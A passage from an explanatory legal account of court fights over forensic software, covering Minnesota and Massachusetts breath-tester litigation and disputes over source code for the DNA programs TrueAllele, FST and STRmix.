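Trial judges eventually granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases. The Minnesota Supreme Court assigned the disputes to a single trial judge, Jerome Abrams, in January 2010 to avoid inconsistent rulings on the same program. The court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) sets out the arrangement. Abrams took every civil licence case that raised the source code issue. He took a criminal case only if both sides agreed, or if it was on a list of pending prosecutions and the defendant had no public defender. Public defenders had opposed consolidating their clients' cases.

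The code filled more than 1,113 printed pages. The drivers hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse it, and the firm concluded that the devices gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The drivers continued their challenge with other experts at a hearing in December 2010, but Abrams found that the firm's report cast "a large shadow over the hearing".

One of these experts, Karl Schubert, had read the code line by line for the same firm and helped to write its report. He testified for the drivers directly, and the State called the firm's vice president to contradict him. Schubert objected mainly that the device printed results without a margin of error. Minnesota had asked bidders for a systematic error of no more than 3 percent or 0.003, whichever was larger. At the legal limit of 0.08, that allows a range of 0.077 to 0.083. Schubert put the real margin at 10 percent, or 0.072 to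 0.088. Abrams thought Schubert had misread his main source, a study of human breath samples, which vary more than the laboratory standards the State had in mind. Abrams ruled that whether results should carry a margin of error was in any case a policy question unrelated to the code.

Timothy Black, a systems consultant, had travelled to Kentucky and spent six and a half hours with the code. He found that the device hardly tested itself and did not, for instance, detect an unplugged heater. Its radio interference detector reacted only to frequencies between 148 and 156 megahertz, while mobile phones operate at around 900. The State's expert, Stephen Nuspl, replied that an operator watches the machine and can keep phones away from it. Abrams compared Black's video of the experiments to a home movie and preferred Nuspl's account, largely because Black had documented so little of his testing.

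The drivers had more success with a fault in how the device accepted a breath. The device normally required at least 1.1 litres, but in the software version then in use, a failsafe raised this minimum to about 1.8 litres if the driver blew very hard. A driver who gave enough breath by the ordinary standard could therefore get a printout reading "deficient sample". Employees of the state's forensic laboratory had been discussing the change with CMI by email since 2006, and their tests confirmed that very hard blowing could trigger it.

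### Why a number stayed in and a "deficient sample" did not

Abrams admitted the numerical results into evidence. The failsafe affected whether the device accepted a breath sample, but the evidence did not persuade him that it altered the alcohol measurement of an accepted sample. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his ruling in June 2012, holding that the State had to show that the results were more likely than not reliable, and that it had done so.

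A "deficient sample" report was different because either the driver or the software could have caused it. Under Minnesota law, a driver who fails to give two adequate samples has refused the test, and a first offender can lose their licence for at least a year. Abrams excluded these reports unless the State had other evidence that the failsafe was not to blame, such as an officer's testimony that the driver had not blown exceptionally hard. This testimony is weak evidence, since an officer can only estimate the force of someone's breath. The majority said, however, that the driver could respond with contrary facts and expert evidence about the failsafe.

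Abrams barred drivers from using the code defects they had alleged at their individual trials, even to attack the weight of a numerical result. The Supreme Court agreed that the defects were irrelevant because they did not affect the measurement. Drivers could still dispute the test solution or the operator's conduct, and they could reopen the code issue with new evidence or a substantial new analysis.

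Three justices dissented from this part of the ruling. Page argued that letting drivers ask whether an officer had kept phones away from the device was of little use if they could not explain why that mattered. The majority replied that experts could still testify about the effects of radio interference, though not about the code's failure to detect it. Holding a single hearing saved the courts from holding thousands, but it also meant that Black's poor record-keeping counted against drivers who had never met him.

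### Camblin and the right to a hearing

In Massachusetts, a statute made breath-test results admissible, and until 2015 judges admitted them without question. Kirk Camblin and sixty-one other defendants asked a court to exclude results from the Alcotest 7110, the device in *Chun*, partly because of its source code. They lost at first, but in *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (2015) the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the statute did not excuse the judge from considering the code's reliability, and sent the case back for a reliability hearing under the state's version of *Daubert*. Insurance Journal's *Mass. High Court Orders Hearing on Alcotest Breathalyzer's Reliability* (2015) quotes the court's explanation that the 7110 was the first device to combine an infrared test with a fuel cell, and that courts had not considered the reliability of its code.

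After the hearing, the trial judge ruled for the prosecution, finding the device capable of producing reliable results. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court affirmed his decision in its second *Commonwealth v. Camblin* opinion (2017), nine years after the April 2008 complaint against Camblin. The police had started replacing the 7110 in 2011.

### The Alcotest 9510 and the missing worksheets

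Drivers tested on the replacement, the Alcotest 9510, brought their own challenge. The courts combined 599 cases before one judge, Robert Brennan, under the name *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, and paused thousands of others. According to the Vineyard Gazette, the drivers disputed the accuracy and security of the source code and the assumed ratio between alcohol in blood and in breath. They also objected to the methods of the Office of Alcohol Testing, the unit of the state police laboratory that calibrated and certified every device. Casey Silvia, who had been one of the lead prosecutors, writes in *Breath Test Litigation Update* (2023) that the office's methods proved to be the critical issue.

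According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), Brennan ruled in February 2017, after ten days of expert testimony, that the 9510 could produce reliable results. But the office had adopted no written calibration protocol until September 2014, and before then its staff passed on procedures by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan presumed that results from devices the office had certified between June 2011 and 14 September 2014 were unreliable, though prosecutors could still try to prove that a particular device had been sound.

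He did not know that the laboratory had given him an incomplete record. Before the hearing he had ordered it to produce all its certification worksheets for the 9510, the forms on which staff recorded each attempt to calibrate a device. It produced 1,976 and said there were no others. Only eleven showed a failed calibration. In August 2017, while prosecutors were trying to save a test result in one driver's case, it emerged that the laboratory had withheld worksheets showing failed calibrations of that device. A response to a freedom-of-information request revealed many more. The two sides eventually agreed that the laboratory had intentionally withheld 432 such worksheets, and that these were exculpatory, meaning favourable to the defence.

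The missing forms made a large difference to the picture. On the worksheets first produced, about one calibration attempt in 180 had failed. With the other 432 included, the figure was 443 out of 2,408, or 18 percent. (This is a share of worksheets, not devices, because a device that failed and then passed would generate two.)

Melissa O'Meara, the office's supervising scientist, had told her staff to leave worksheets from failed calibrations out of discovery. She told state investigators that she regarded them as "data not reported". She reasoned that the earlier failures proved nothing because no driver had blown into a device that had not passed calibration. But before September 2014, staff would set a failed device aside for a while and test it again, and they sent it to the manufacturer only if it failed a second time. A driver tested on a device that had passed on the second attempt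 therefore had good reason to ask why it had failed earlier.

The investigators found that the office had withheld records before *Ananias*. It gave prosecutors a request form with four checkboxes and demanded a court order for anything else. When a judge in an earlier case ordered it to hand over all maintenance records for a device, it supplied the manufacturer's repair papers but withheld its own. The prosecutors in *Ananias* did not know about the failed worksheets, so they had assured Brennan in good faith that the State had complied. Their ignorance did not help the State, because the Supreme Judicial Court treated the office as part of the prosecution team.

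Reading the source code would not have exposed any of this. Calibration records, by contrast, would not have revealed the fault in Minnesota's failsafe, because it affected whether the device accepted a breath. A device could measure a known sample correctly and still reject a driver who blew too hard. A defendant who obtains only the code, or only the device's certificate, can therefore miss a serious fault. Useful maintenance records include failed calibrations, the laboratory's own repair notes, and the written procedure that staff were supposed to follow.

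### How long the exclusion lasted

After the disclosures, the State agreed to a longer exclusion period and, except in the most serious cases, stopped trying to prove that individual devices had been reliable. It proposed to end the period on 31 August 2017, when the drivers received the missing worksheets. The drivers wanted it to last until an outside body had accredited the office. In January 2019 Brennan instead set seven conditions for ending it, including a credible application for accreditation, a written disclosure policy, and staff training on exculpatory evidence.

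The Massachusetts District Court's *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2019) found that the office had completed all the required reforms to disclosure and training by 18 April 2019. The last step was to post information about the accreditation requirements online. The office did not repair the devices on that date. Judge Brennan admitted results from devices that the office had calibrated and certified on or after 18 April. He rejected the State's proposal to use the date of the driver's test because his earlier orders had depended on when the office certified the device.

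Techdirt (2022) reported that Brennan barred breath-test results again in late 2021 over concerns about accuracy and oversight, then readmitted them less than three months later. The laboratory is now accredited, and its *Scope of Accreditation* (ANAB, 2025) gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.005 for calibrating the 9510 at readings from 0.080 to 0.199. Abrams had declined to require a figure of this kind on Minnesota's printouts. The ANAB figure covers calibration, so it does not include how much one person's breath samples vary.

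### The remedy in Hallinan

Lindsay Hallinan had not taken part in the *Ananias* litigation. Police stopped her at a checkpoint in October 2013, and a 9510 gave a reading of 0.23. Her lawyer thought the case unwinnable, so she admitted to facts sufficient for a guilty finding. When she later asked to withdraw the admission, Brennan refused. State law required her to connect the office's misconduct to her own case, and she had not requested its records at the time. Her difficulty resembles Underdahl's because she would have had to request documents that the office was hiding even from people who requested them.

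In April 2023 the Supreme Judicial Court removed that requirement for everyone affected. Courts now presume "egregious government misconduct" in these defendants' cases, and the State cannot rebut that presumption. The defendants must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. If they win a new trial, the State cannot use the breath test. If they are convicted again, the new sentence cannot be harsher than the first, provided the first was lawful.

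The court refused to dismiss the cases, because prosecutors can also prove drunk driving through an officer's observations, sobriety tests or the driver's own statements. Hallinan's original sentence had unlawfully omitted a mandatory minimum of thirty days' confinement, so the cap would not protect her. The court let her decide whether to go ahead with her motion or drop it.

As first issued, the opinion covered tests taken from 1 June 2011 through 18 April 2019. The final text, quoted in the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Schnupp* (2024), instead covers tests on any 9510 "last calibrated and certified prior to April 18, 2019". The final wording therefore includes a June 2019 test on a device that the office had last certified that January, which the original wording excluded.

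The court put the number of affected defendants at about 27,000, a figure from the agreement in *Ananias*. It counted people with an adverse outcome after a test between June 2011 and August 2017, whether or not the reading was accurate. Most of these cases involved no calibration problem, according to WBUR (2023). The court granted relief because the laboratory had denied defendants the means to find out whether their own cases involved one.

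Results since then have varied with the other evidence and the terms of each plea. Joseph Schnupp, whose reading was 0.18, won the right to withdraw his admission even though he had told police he thought he was around 0.1. In *Commonwealth v. D.H.* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld a refusal to grant another driver a new trial. In *Commonwealth v. Crump* (2025), the same court set aside an order allowing a driver to withdraw his plea, because the judge had held no evidentiary hearing and made no findings of fact.

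*Hallinan* does not mention people convicted on evidence from the older Alcotest 7110. Silvia doubts that the office's failings began only in 2011, when the 9510 arrived, and expects further litigation over whether the remedy should extend to those earlier cases.

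## TrueAllele: when a defendant may inspect a trade secret

TrueAllele is a program that interprets DNA from several people mixed together. A laboratory cannot check an individual TrueAllele result the way it can check a breath tester against a solution of known strength. Cybergenetics, which owns the program, keeps the source code secret, and for most of the 2010s judges rarely made the company show it to defendants. But in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that a murder defendant's expert could examine the code before the trial judge decided whether to admit the result.

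### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare people at about twenty locations in the genome where a short piece of DNA repeats a different number of times in different people. At each location, a person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent. Analysts name an allele by its number of repeats, so someone who inherits 12 repeats from one parent and 14 from the other has the genotype 12,14. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times and sorts the fragments by length. On the resulting graph, a peak's position identifies the allele, and its height reflects how much of that DNA was present.

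One person's DNA gives one or two clear peaks at each location. A sample from a gun that three people have handled may be hard to read, because their peaks overlap and small amounts of DNA give inconsistent results. An allele may produce no peak (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add a peak that belongs to none of the three (drop-in). The copying process also creates small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. Analysts working by hand often have to set such samples aside.

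Probabilistic genotyping software tries to use them by weighing many possible explanations of the same graph:

1. The program proposes a genotype for each contributor and a share of the DNA that each one left.
2. It predicts the peaks that this combination should produce, allowing for drop-out, drop-in and stutter.
3. It scores the combination by how closely the prediction fits the real peaks.
4. It changes the proposal at random and repeats the process many thousands of times, returning more often to combinations that fit well. Statisticians call this technique Markov chain Monte Carlo.
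5. It uses the results to calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect at each location, then multiplies the ratios together.

In a simplified example with invented figures, two people have handled a gun. One is the owner, whose genotype at this location is 10,12. The graph shows tall peaks at 10 and 12, with the 12 slightly taller, and a small peak at 14. The owner's genotype does not include the 14, but the suspect's genotype is 12,14. The table lists the second person's possible genotypes, assuming the 14 is not a false peak.

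| Second person's genotype | Probability of these peaks | Share of population | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12,14 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 10,14 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| 14,14 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 14 and an allele that dropped out | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Total | | 0.19 | 0.050 |

If the suspect was the second person, the probability of these peaks is 0.50. If the second person was someone unrelated, the program averages the probability over every genotype that person might have, weighted by how common each one is, and gets 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 divided by 0.05, or 10.

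Now suppose the programmers had assumed that drop-out happens more often, so that the last genotype scored 0.30 instead of 0.05. The total would rise to 0.07 and the ratio would fall to about 7, although the peaks are the same. A similar change at all twenty locations would make the combined ratio more than 800 times smaller. The combined ratio would still be enormous with a good sample, but with a poor one the assumption could matter a great deal.

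The Appellate Division misdescribed the ratio as the probability that a given person contributed to the sample, compared with the probability that an unrelated person did. That comparison is the odds that the person contributed, which cannot be calculated from the ratio alone.

### What Pickett asked for

Just after 10 p.m. on 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet wounded a ten-year-old girl in a vehicle. The officers chased the men and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route and a semi-automatic pistol along Ferrara's. A grand jury charged both men with murder.

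Analysts using traditional methods identified Pickett as the main contributor to two DNA samples from the mask. They could not interpret the swabs from the guns, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both the mask and the revolver, and did not link Ferrara to anything. Its main contribution to the case against Pickett was therefore the link to the revolver.

No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so prosecutors requested a hearing under *Frye*'s general-acceptance test. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote the code, testified for two days in April 2019. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's new lawyers asked for the source code of the version used in the case, along with its bug reports, change logs, design documents and test records. They also wanted the data behind the validation studies, including any false inclusions and exclusions.

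Perlin stated that the code ran to about 170,000 lines, and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. Cybergenetics initially offered to let one defence expert look at it under these conditions:

- the company would choose the time and place, supervise the visit and record it on video;
- the expert could take notes only by hand, and would have to give them to the company;
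- the expert could not bring in a phone, camera or storage device;
- any breach would carry an automatic penalty of $1 million.

The defence expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not compile or run the code under these terms. The ban on email would also stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians. The defence proposed that he work on a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, use whatever software he needed and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. Its draft order excluded anyone with an interest in a competing product and let the court punish wilful violations.

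Prosecutors offered to host the inspection at their own office and let Adams keep his notes, but they still insisted that he write them by hand. They also kept the $1 million penalty, which would apply even to a negligent breach, and wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

Judge Patrick Arre refused the defence motion in June 2020. His opinion, the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (2020), distinguished the case from *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), in which defendants had sought the algorithms behind a new ballistics scanner. He reasoned that nobody had validated the scanner, whereas TrueAllele had been through many studies and court challenges. He added that the State was already willing to let an expert view the code and take notes. This second reason is in tension with the first, because it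 implies that the defence could reasonably want to see the code. It also leaves open whether an expert could learn anything useful by reading 170,000 lines and taking notes by hand.

### Why the appeal court ordered access

The Appellate Division reversed Arre's decision in February 2021. It held that a defendant facing novel DNA software may have the source code and development records, under a protective order, if he first shows a "particularized need" for them. Judges should consider:

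- whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
- any other relevant facts particular to the case.

Pickett satisfied the first two largely through Adams's twenty-four-page declaration, which explained what he would examine and why. In *Ghigliotty*, the same court had found a request premature because no expert had supported it. The quality of the filings explains much of the difference between the two outcomes, as it did for the two Minnesota drivers in *Underdahl*.

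The judges also relied on faults found in two other DNA programs, STRmix and New York's Forensic Statistical Tool. They acknowledged that these did not prove TrueAllele was faulty, but its validation studies had not examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method, which a panel of presidential science advisers had urged independent scientists to check. Seven of the thirty-six studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and was acknowledged for his guidance in the seventh.

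Upturn, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the defence, pointed out that Cybergenetics had analysed Pickett's samples with a newer version of the program than any in the validation studies. This alone seems a good reason to disclose the change logs, which would show whether the company had altered anything the earlier tests depended on.

The court left the details of the inspection terms to Arre but rejected most of what the State wanted. A model order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California, where some very large technology companies litigate, sets no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print portions of code. Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight and a half years also worked against him, because it suggested that nobody could review the program properly just by reading it.

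The judges cited, as a fact particular to the case, that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it against. They inferred that examining the code was the closest available substitute. The premise is correct for a single ratio, but the inference goes too far. Testers can run mixtures of known origin through the program and count how often the ratio supports a match to someone who did not contribute. Neither those tests nor a code review that found no bugs would show that the ratio in Pickett's case was right.

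### The case for keeping the code closed

The State asked the same judges to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors argued that the opinion relied on incorrect information and undervalued the scientific evidence. The court denied the motion on 2 March. Two days later, the New Jersey Supreme Court put the order on hold while it considered whether to take the case.

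Amanda Schwartz, a deputy attorney general, made the fullest argument against disclosure to that court in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*. She argued that *Frye* requires general acceptance, not proof that a program is infallible. Forensic scientists establish acceptance by testing, she argued, and neither their validation guidelines nor the relevant national standards call for code review. She added that even the crime laboratories that use TrueAllele do not have its source code.

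She also disputed the lesson the judges had drawn from the other DNA programs. In her account, users and developers had first noticed strange results and then traced the cause in the code, and nobody had found a fault in such software by reading the code without a strange result to investigate. Pickett's lawyers were asking for the code, but prosecutors complained that the defence expert had declined to test the program itself, which Cybergenetics let defence teams do online.

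This is a good argument against reading code without testing, but a weaker one against disclosure. An engineer who uses an odd result to decide where to look still needs access to the code. The most useful arrangement would let an expert run unusual samples and then trace the program's steps through the code, which the State's terms prevented. The claim about reading code also doesn't hold for all detection software. Draeger's expert found the Alcotest's buffer overflow after the *Chun* court opened the firmware to review.

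Cybergenetics also had a commercial argument. Perlin declared that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. The risk is real, because a leak cannot be undone and the loss would be hard to prove in court, which may explain why the company wanted a fixed penalty. But both sides' proposed terms already barred anyone working on a competing product. Adams doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability of that size, so the penalty might have prevented leaks mainly by deterring experts from inspecting the code at all. The attorney general's office conceded at oral argument that disclosure would not prejudice the State.

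Schwartz had a fairer complaint about procedure. The appeal court had accepted Adams's written declaration although no prosecutor had cross-examined him. In an earlier case in Washington State, Adams had admitted under questioning that he had no background in statistics, mathematics or biology. Schwartz asked for a hearing at which both experts would testify about the need for the code. The appeal court replied that the State had never requested one.

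She also pointed out that TrueAllele can help defendants. In *State v. Gates* (2020), the Georgia Supreme Court upheld a new trial for a man convicted of a 1970s murder, after the program excluded him as a source of the DNA on a belt and tie used to bind the victim. If courts exclude TrueAllele because its code is not disclosed, prisoners like Gates could lose access to it too. The Appellate Division noted that the State would have an equal interest in examining the code if a defendant relied on the program.

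### Chubbs and Wakefield

California had reached the opposite result six years earlier. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), prosecutors relied on TrueAllele to charge Martell Chubbs with a 1977 killing. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the source code under a protective order and, when Cybergenetics refused, excluded the DNA result. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. California's trade-secret privilege required Chubbs to make a specific showing that he needed the code to test the evidence, and the court found that he had not. It did not accept the offer of a protective order as a substitute.

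*Chubbs* and *Pickett* therefore applied similar tests, but the evidence of need and the local law differed. Pickett could point to faults that reviewers had reported in rival programs after *Chubbs*. New Jersey also gives criminal defendants unusually broad discovery, and its highest court had already arranged a code review in *Chun*.

New York's highest court considered TrueAllele when it reviewed John Wakefield's conviction. In *The People v. John Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in finding the program's approach generally accepted, including its use of peaks so faint that conventional analysis treats them as unreliable. Russell and Mann (2022), in *Disclosure of Software Source Code Not Required to Establish Acceptance*, emphasised that the prosecution had got the evidence admitted without ever giving the defence the source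 code.

Two years earlier, in *People v. Williams* (2020), the same court had ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted results from another DNA program without a full hearing. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) explains that Wakefield's judge had held the hearing, so the question on appeal was whether his conclusion was reasonable. A reasonable conclusion can be upheld even if it is wrong, so the ruling is weaker support for TrueAllele than a finding by the appeal judges themselves that the code works.

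Wakefield also claimed a constitutional right to confront the program. In 2019, a lower appeals court accepted that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, though many courts hold that machine output is not. But the court treated Perlin as the person making the statement, and Wakefield had been able to question him because he had testified. The highest court also rejected the confrontation claim. That answer is easier to accept for a program with one principal author than for software written by a changing team, whose members may each understand only part of it.

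A concurring opinion gave more support to disclosure. In the passage quoted by the New York Appellate Digest (2022), it described a protective order as a familiar way to respect both the right to present a defence and the company's commercial interests. That came too late to help Wakefield, but according to the opinion, judges could make such an order in a suitable future case. The New York Appellate Digest treats the question as open. Prosecutors have since cited *Wakefield* as a reason to admit TrueAllele results without another *Frye* hearing.

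### A "house of cards"?

By 2021, eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code, according to New Jersey's Appellate Division. The judges gave those decisions little weight because so many traced back to *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania ruling that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. *Foley* cited two peer-reviewed studies without mentioning that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, repeated its reasoning, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting line of authority a "house of cards".

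The criticism applies to some of these rulings more than others. According to Schwartz, several courts had heard live testimony about the software, including from Adams. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), Adams told a Nebraska judge that TrueAllele had achieved only the "illusion of validation", because nobody had tested it by the standards of software engineering. The Nebraska Supreme Court considered and rejected this argument, noting that Perlin had played no part in ten of the validation studies and that his co-authors on the published ones had risked their own reputations.

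The New Jersey judges were wrong to suggest that earlier courts had not scrutinised the computer science at all, but right that none had established whether the code did what Perlin said it did. *Simmer* shows that a court can hear the objection and still find the testing sufficient. A ruling that merely cites *Foley* adds almost nothing, because it is not an independent assessment.

The list of rulings is also incomplete, and its main compiler, Cybergenetics, has an interest in it. In *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code*, Natalie Murphy (2024) examined the log of court decisions on the company's website. It showed thirty-eight admissions in thirty-nine American cases, but higher courts had affirmed only six of those rulings. At least two Georgia judges had accepted the program's reliability without a hearing. Murphy also learned by word of mouth that a Louisiana judge had excluded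 TrueAllele evidence in 2022. The company had not listed that ruling, although it had added two favourable ones from 2023.

The only exclusion on the list came from Montgomery County, Maryland. Murphy reports that the judge there found that analysts had applied the program unreliably in that case. The ruling did not depend on a flaw in the source code, and a defendant with full access to the code could still have missed the problem.

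Outsiders can run known samples through TrueAllele without seeing its code, so Murphy overstates her case when she argues that secret code makes the program impossible to test meaningfully and that it therefore fails *Daubert*. But without the code, they cannot rule out rare faults or see which assumptions drive a disputed result.

### What access has amounted to since

The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) treated *Pickett* and another February 2021 ruling as a sign that courts were becoming more receptive to demands for the code. Before then, by Cybergenetics' count, defence teams had tried and failed to get it twenty times in recent years. Schwartz complained that within a month of *Pickett*, the state had received two requests citing the decision in a child pornography case that involved no DNA.

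The outcome for Pickett himself is much less clear. No published opinion reports that a defence expert completed a review of the code on remand, or that Arre finished the *Frye* hearing. The court in *Pickett* asked partly whether computer scientists generally accept TrueAllele, which matters less since New Jersey moved away from *Frye* in 2023. The court's concern about whether the code correctly implements the method should matter at least as much as before.

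Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who supported Pickett's request in a brief, told Murphy that court orders against Cybergenetics had produced only "theatrical access". Matthews has long campaigned for disclosure, so her assessment is not neutral, but the company's published terms lend it some support.

Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023) offers experts three months' use of the working program. Experts retained by a defendant can also ask to inspect the source code at the company's law firm in Pittsburgh. They may now type their notes on a computer the company provides, a change that resolves one of Adams's complaints. A company representative must still stay in the room throughout, and the defence must pay the full cost. The terms do not mention compiling or running the code, so an expert may have to test the program in one place and read its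 code in another. All disclosure remains at the company's "sole discretion", and the company can change the policy without notice. A defendant who needs more access still has to persuade a judge to order it.

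## STRmix and New York's Forensic Statistical Tool: coding faults and error rates

The judges in *Pickett* ordered access to TrueAllele's code partly because of faults in two other programs, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and STRmix. Like TrueAllele, both calculate a likelihood ratio from a DNA mixture. A defence expert exposed FST's main problem by reading its code. STRmix's developers and users found its faults by checking results, and the developers dispute much of what Pickett's supporters said about those faults.

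### An undocumented function in FST

FST belonged to a public body, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner. Its laboratory staff devised the method, and consultants programmed it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, and about fifty other jurisdictions sent it samples. The laboratory called the code proprietary and refused to show it to defence lawyers.

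In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun-possession case, police found two handguns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that FST's source code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether to admit the results, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand over the code, but her protective order barred the defence from discussing or sharing what it saw.

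The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who later sought TrueAllele's code for Pickett, found a function that removed data from the calculation without telling the user. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains that, at each location in the genome, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, FST dropped that location, and the report did not mention it.

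When almost everyone carries alleles that are already in the mixture at a given DNA location, that location usually reveals little about who contributed. But it can help a suspect whose rare allele is missing from the mixture, because its absence is evidence that he did not contribute.

The laboratory had added the function soon after it began using FST in 2011. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, said in an affidavit that he and his colleagues had found a mathematical problem that could skew results, so they took the program offline and had parts of it recoded. They ran a "performance check" and resumed casework that July. They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. Lien justified this by saying the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic.

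In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order. The laboratory did not object, though its general counsel wrote that the laboratory would continue to defend FST. Caproni unsealed the code the next month, and ProPublica published it online.

Publication let outsiders measure what the function did. Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. In 36 of 1,245 comparisons with true contributors, the result moved to a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale, which runs from "limited" to "very strong" support. Three true contributors went from included to excluded, and one went from excluded to included.

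To see the effect on innocent people, the team compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors, for 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, and contrasted their false inclusion rate of 0.08 percent with the 0.03 percent in the laboratory's study. That contrast is unfair to FST because the team had picked only mixtures in which the function dropped data. The figures in their appendix also weaken the conclusion. If only the ratio that the laboratory would have reported is counted, FST produced 23 false inclusions whether the function was on or off. Turning the function on created five false inclusions and removed five others.

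An innocent defendant among the first five would not have benefited from the others' good luck, or known that FST had dropped data that favoured him. The laboratory could have discovered in 2011, by rerunning its own validation samples, that the change affected nearly a quarter of them. FST also fits poorly with Schwartz's argument in *Pickett* that people find faults in DNA software through strange results and not by reading code. The laboratory noticed the strange results, but the defence learned of the faulty repair only from the code.

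Almost all judges admitted FST results, but Judge Mark Dwyer excluded them in two Brooklyn cases in 2014 and two Manhattan cases in October 2017. He doubted that scientists accepted a program that no other laboratory had adopted. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), a federal appeals court found FST generally accepted. New York's highest court was more cautious about FST that year in *People v. Williams*.

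### STRmix's published list of faults

New York City's laboratory retired FST at the start of 2017. NYC OCME's *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data* describes the laboratory's later testing of STRmix for its own use. Government forensic scientists in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix, and they publish its known coding faults. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, updated in May 2024, lists fifteen faults that could affect a reported ratio.

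The developers describe most of the effects as small, and for several they say the usual change was less than a factor of ten. One early fault counted some of the suspect's alleles twice. Another made the program use the same random starting point for every run begun between midnight and 1 a.m.

A potentially more serious fault occurred when the program's iteration count exceeded its limit of about 2.15 billion. Most such runs failed with an error message, but a few finished with the wrong weights and could exclude a true contributor. The developers had corrected the fault in version 2.3 but accidentally reintroduced it in version 2.4 while making the code more efficient, so a validation study of version 2.3 would not have shown whether later versions had it. The developers argue that an analyst who reviewed the program's diagnostics should have noticed a problem.

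The best-known fault came to light in Queensland in December 2014. It occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances that the developers had not specifically tested. Briefs supporting Pickett claimed that it had produced false results in sixty criminal cases. STRmix (2021) replied that Queensland had reissued statements in only 24 of the sixty, always before the case reached court, and that the changes were minor. Some reported ratios did not change because Australian laboratories cap them at 100 billion. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 instances of the fault.

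The company also denied that independent code review had found any of the software's faults. Unusual results in ordinary use revealed three of the fourteen faults found after release. Users and developers found the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. Defence experts and others had inspected the code three times without detecting a fault that affected performance, although some faults were present at the time.

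This is good evidence that reading code is an unreliable way to find errors, and a reason not to take much comfort from a review that finds none. The company's most productive method of finding faults, recalculating the intermediate steps, also requires access to those steps.

The rebuttal corrected some careless claims. One brief had cited ratios of 189 billion from TrueAllele and 13,000 from another method as evidence that TrueAllele and STRmix disagree, but the lower figure came from an older manual calculation. Pickett's lawyers had also quoted a Washington State court's finding in *State v. Fair* that Adams had identified problems in the code that harmed STRmix's performance. The company says the transcript shows only that he had learned important things from the code that he could not have learned elsewhere, but even that is a reason to give the defence access.

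STRmix's policy allows defence experts to inspect the code without a court order if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is more generous than Cybergenetics' terms at the time of *Pickett*. However, secrecy after an inspection can prevent other defendants from learning what an expert found. In *Johnson*, the protective order kept Adams's full findings from the public for more than a year, while other people were contesting FST results.

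### Error rates when the output is a ratio

The number of coding faults does not show how often a program misleads a court. To measure that, testers need samples from known contributors and a definition of error suited to a program that reports a ratio rather than a yes or no. The *Pickett* judges observed that a ratio has no true value to check it against. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reaches the same conclusion, because the ratio depends on the model and assumptions used to calculate it.

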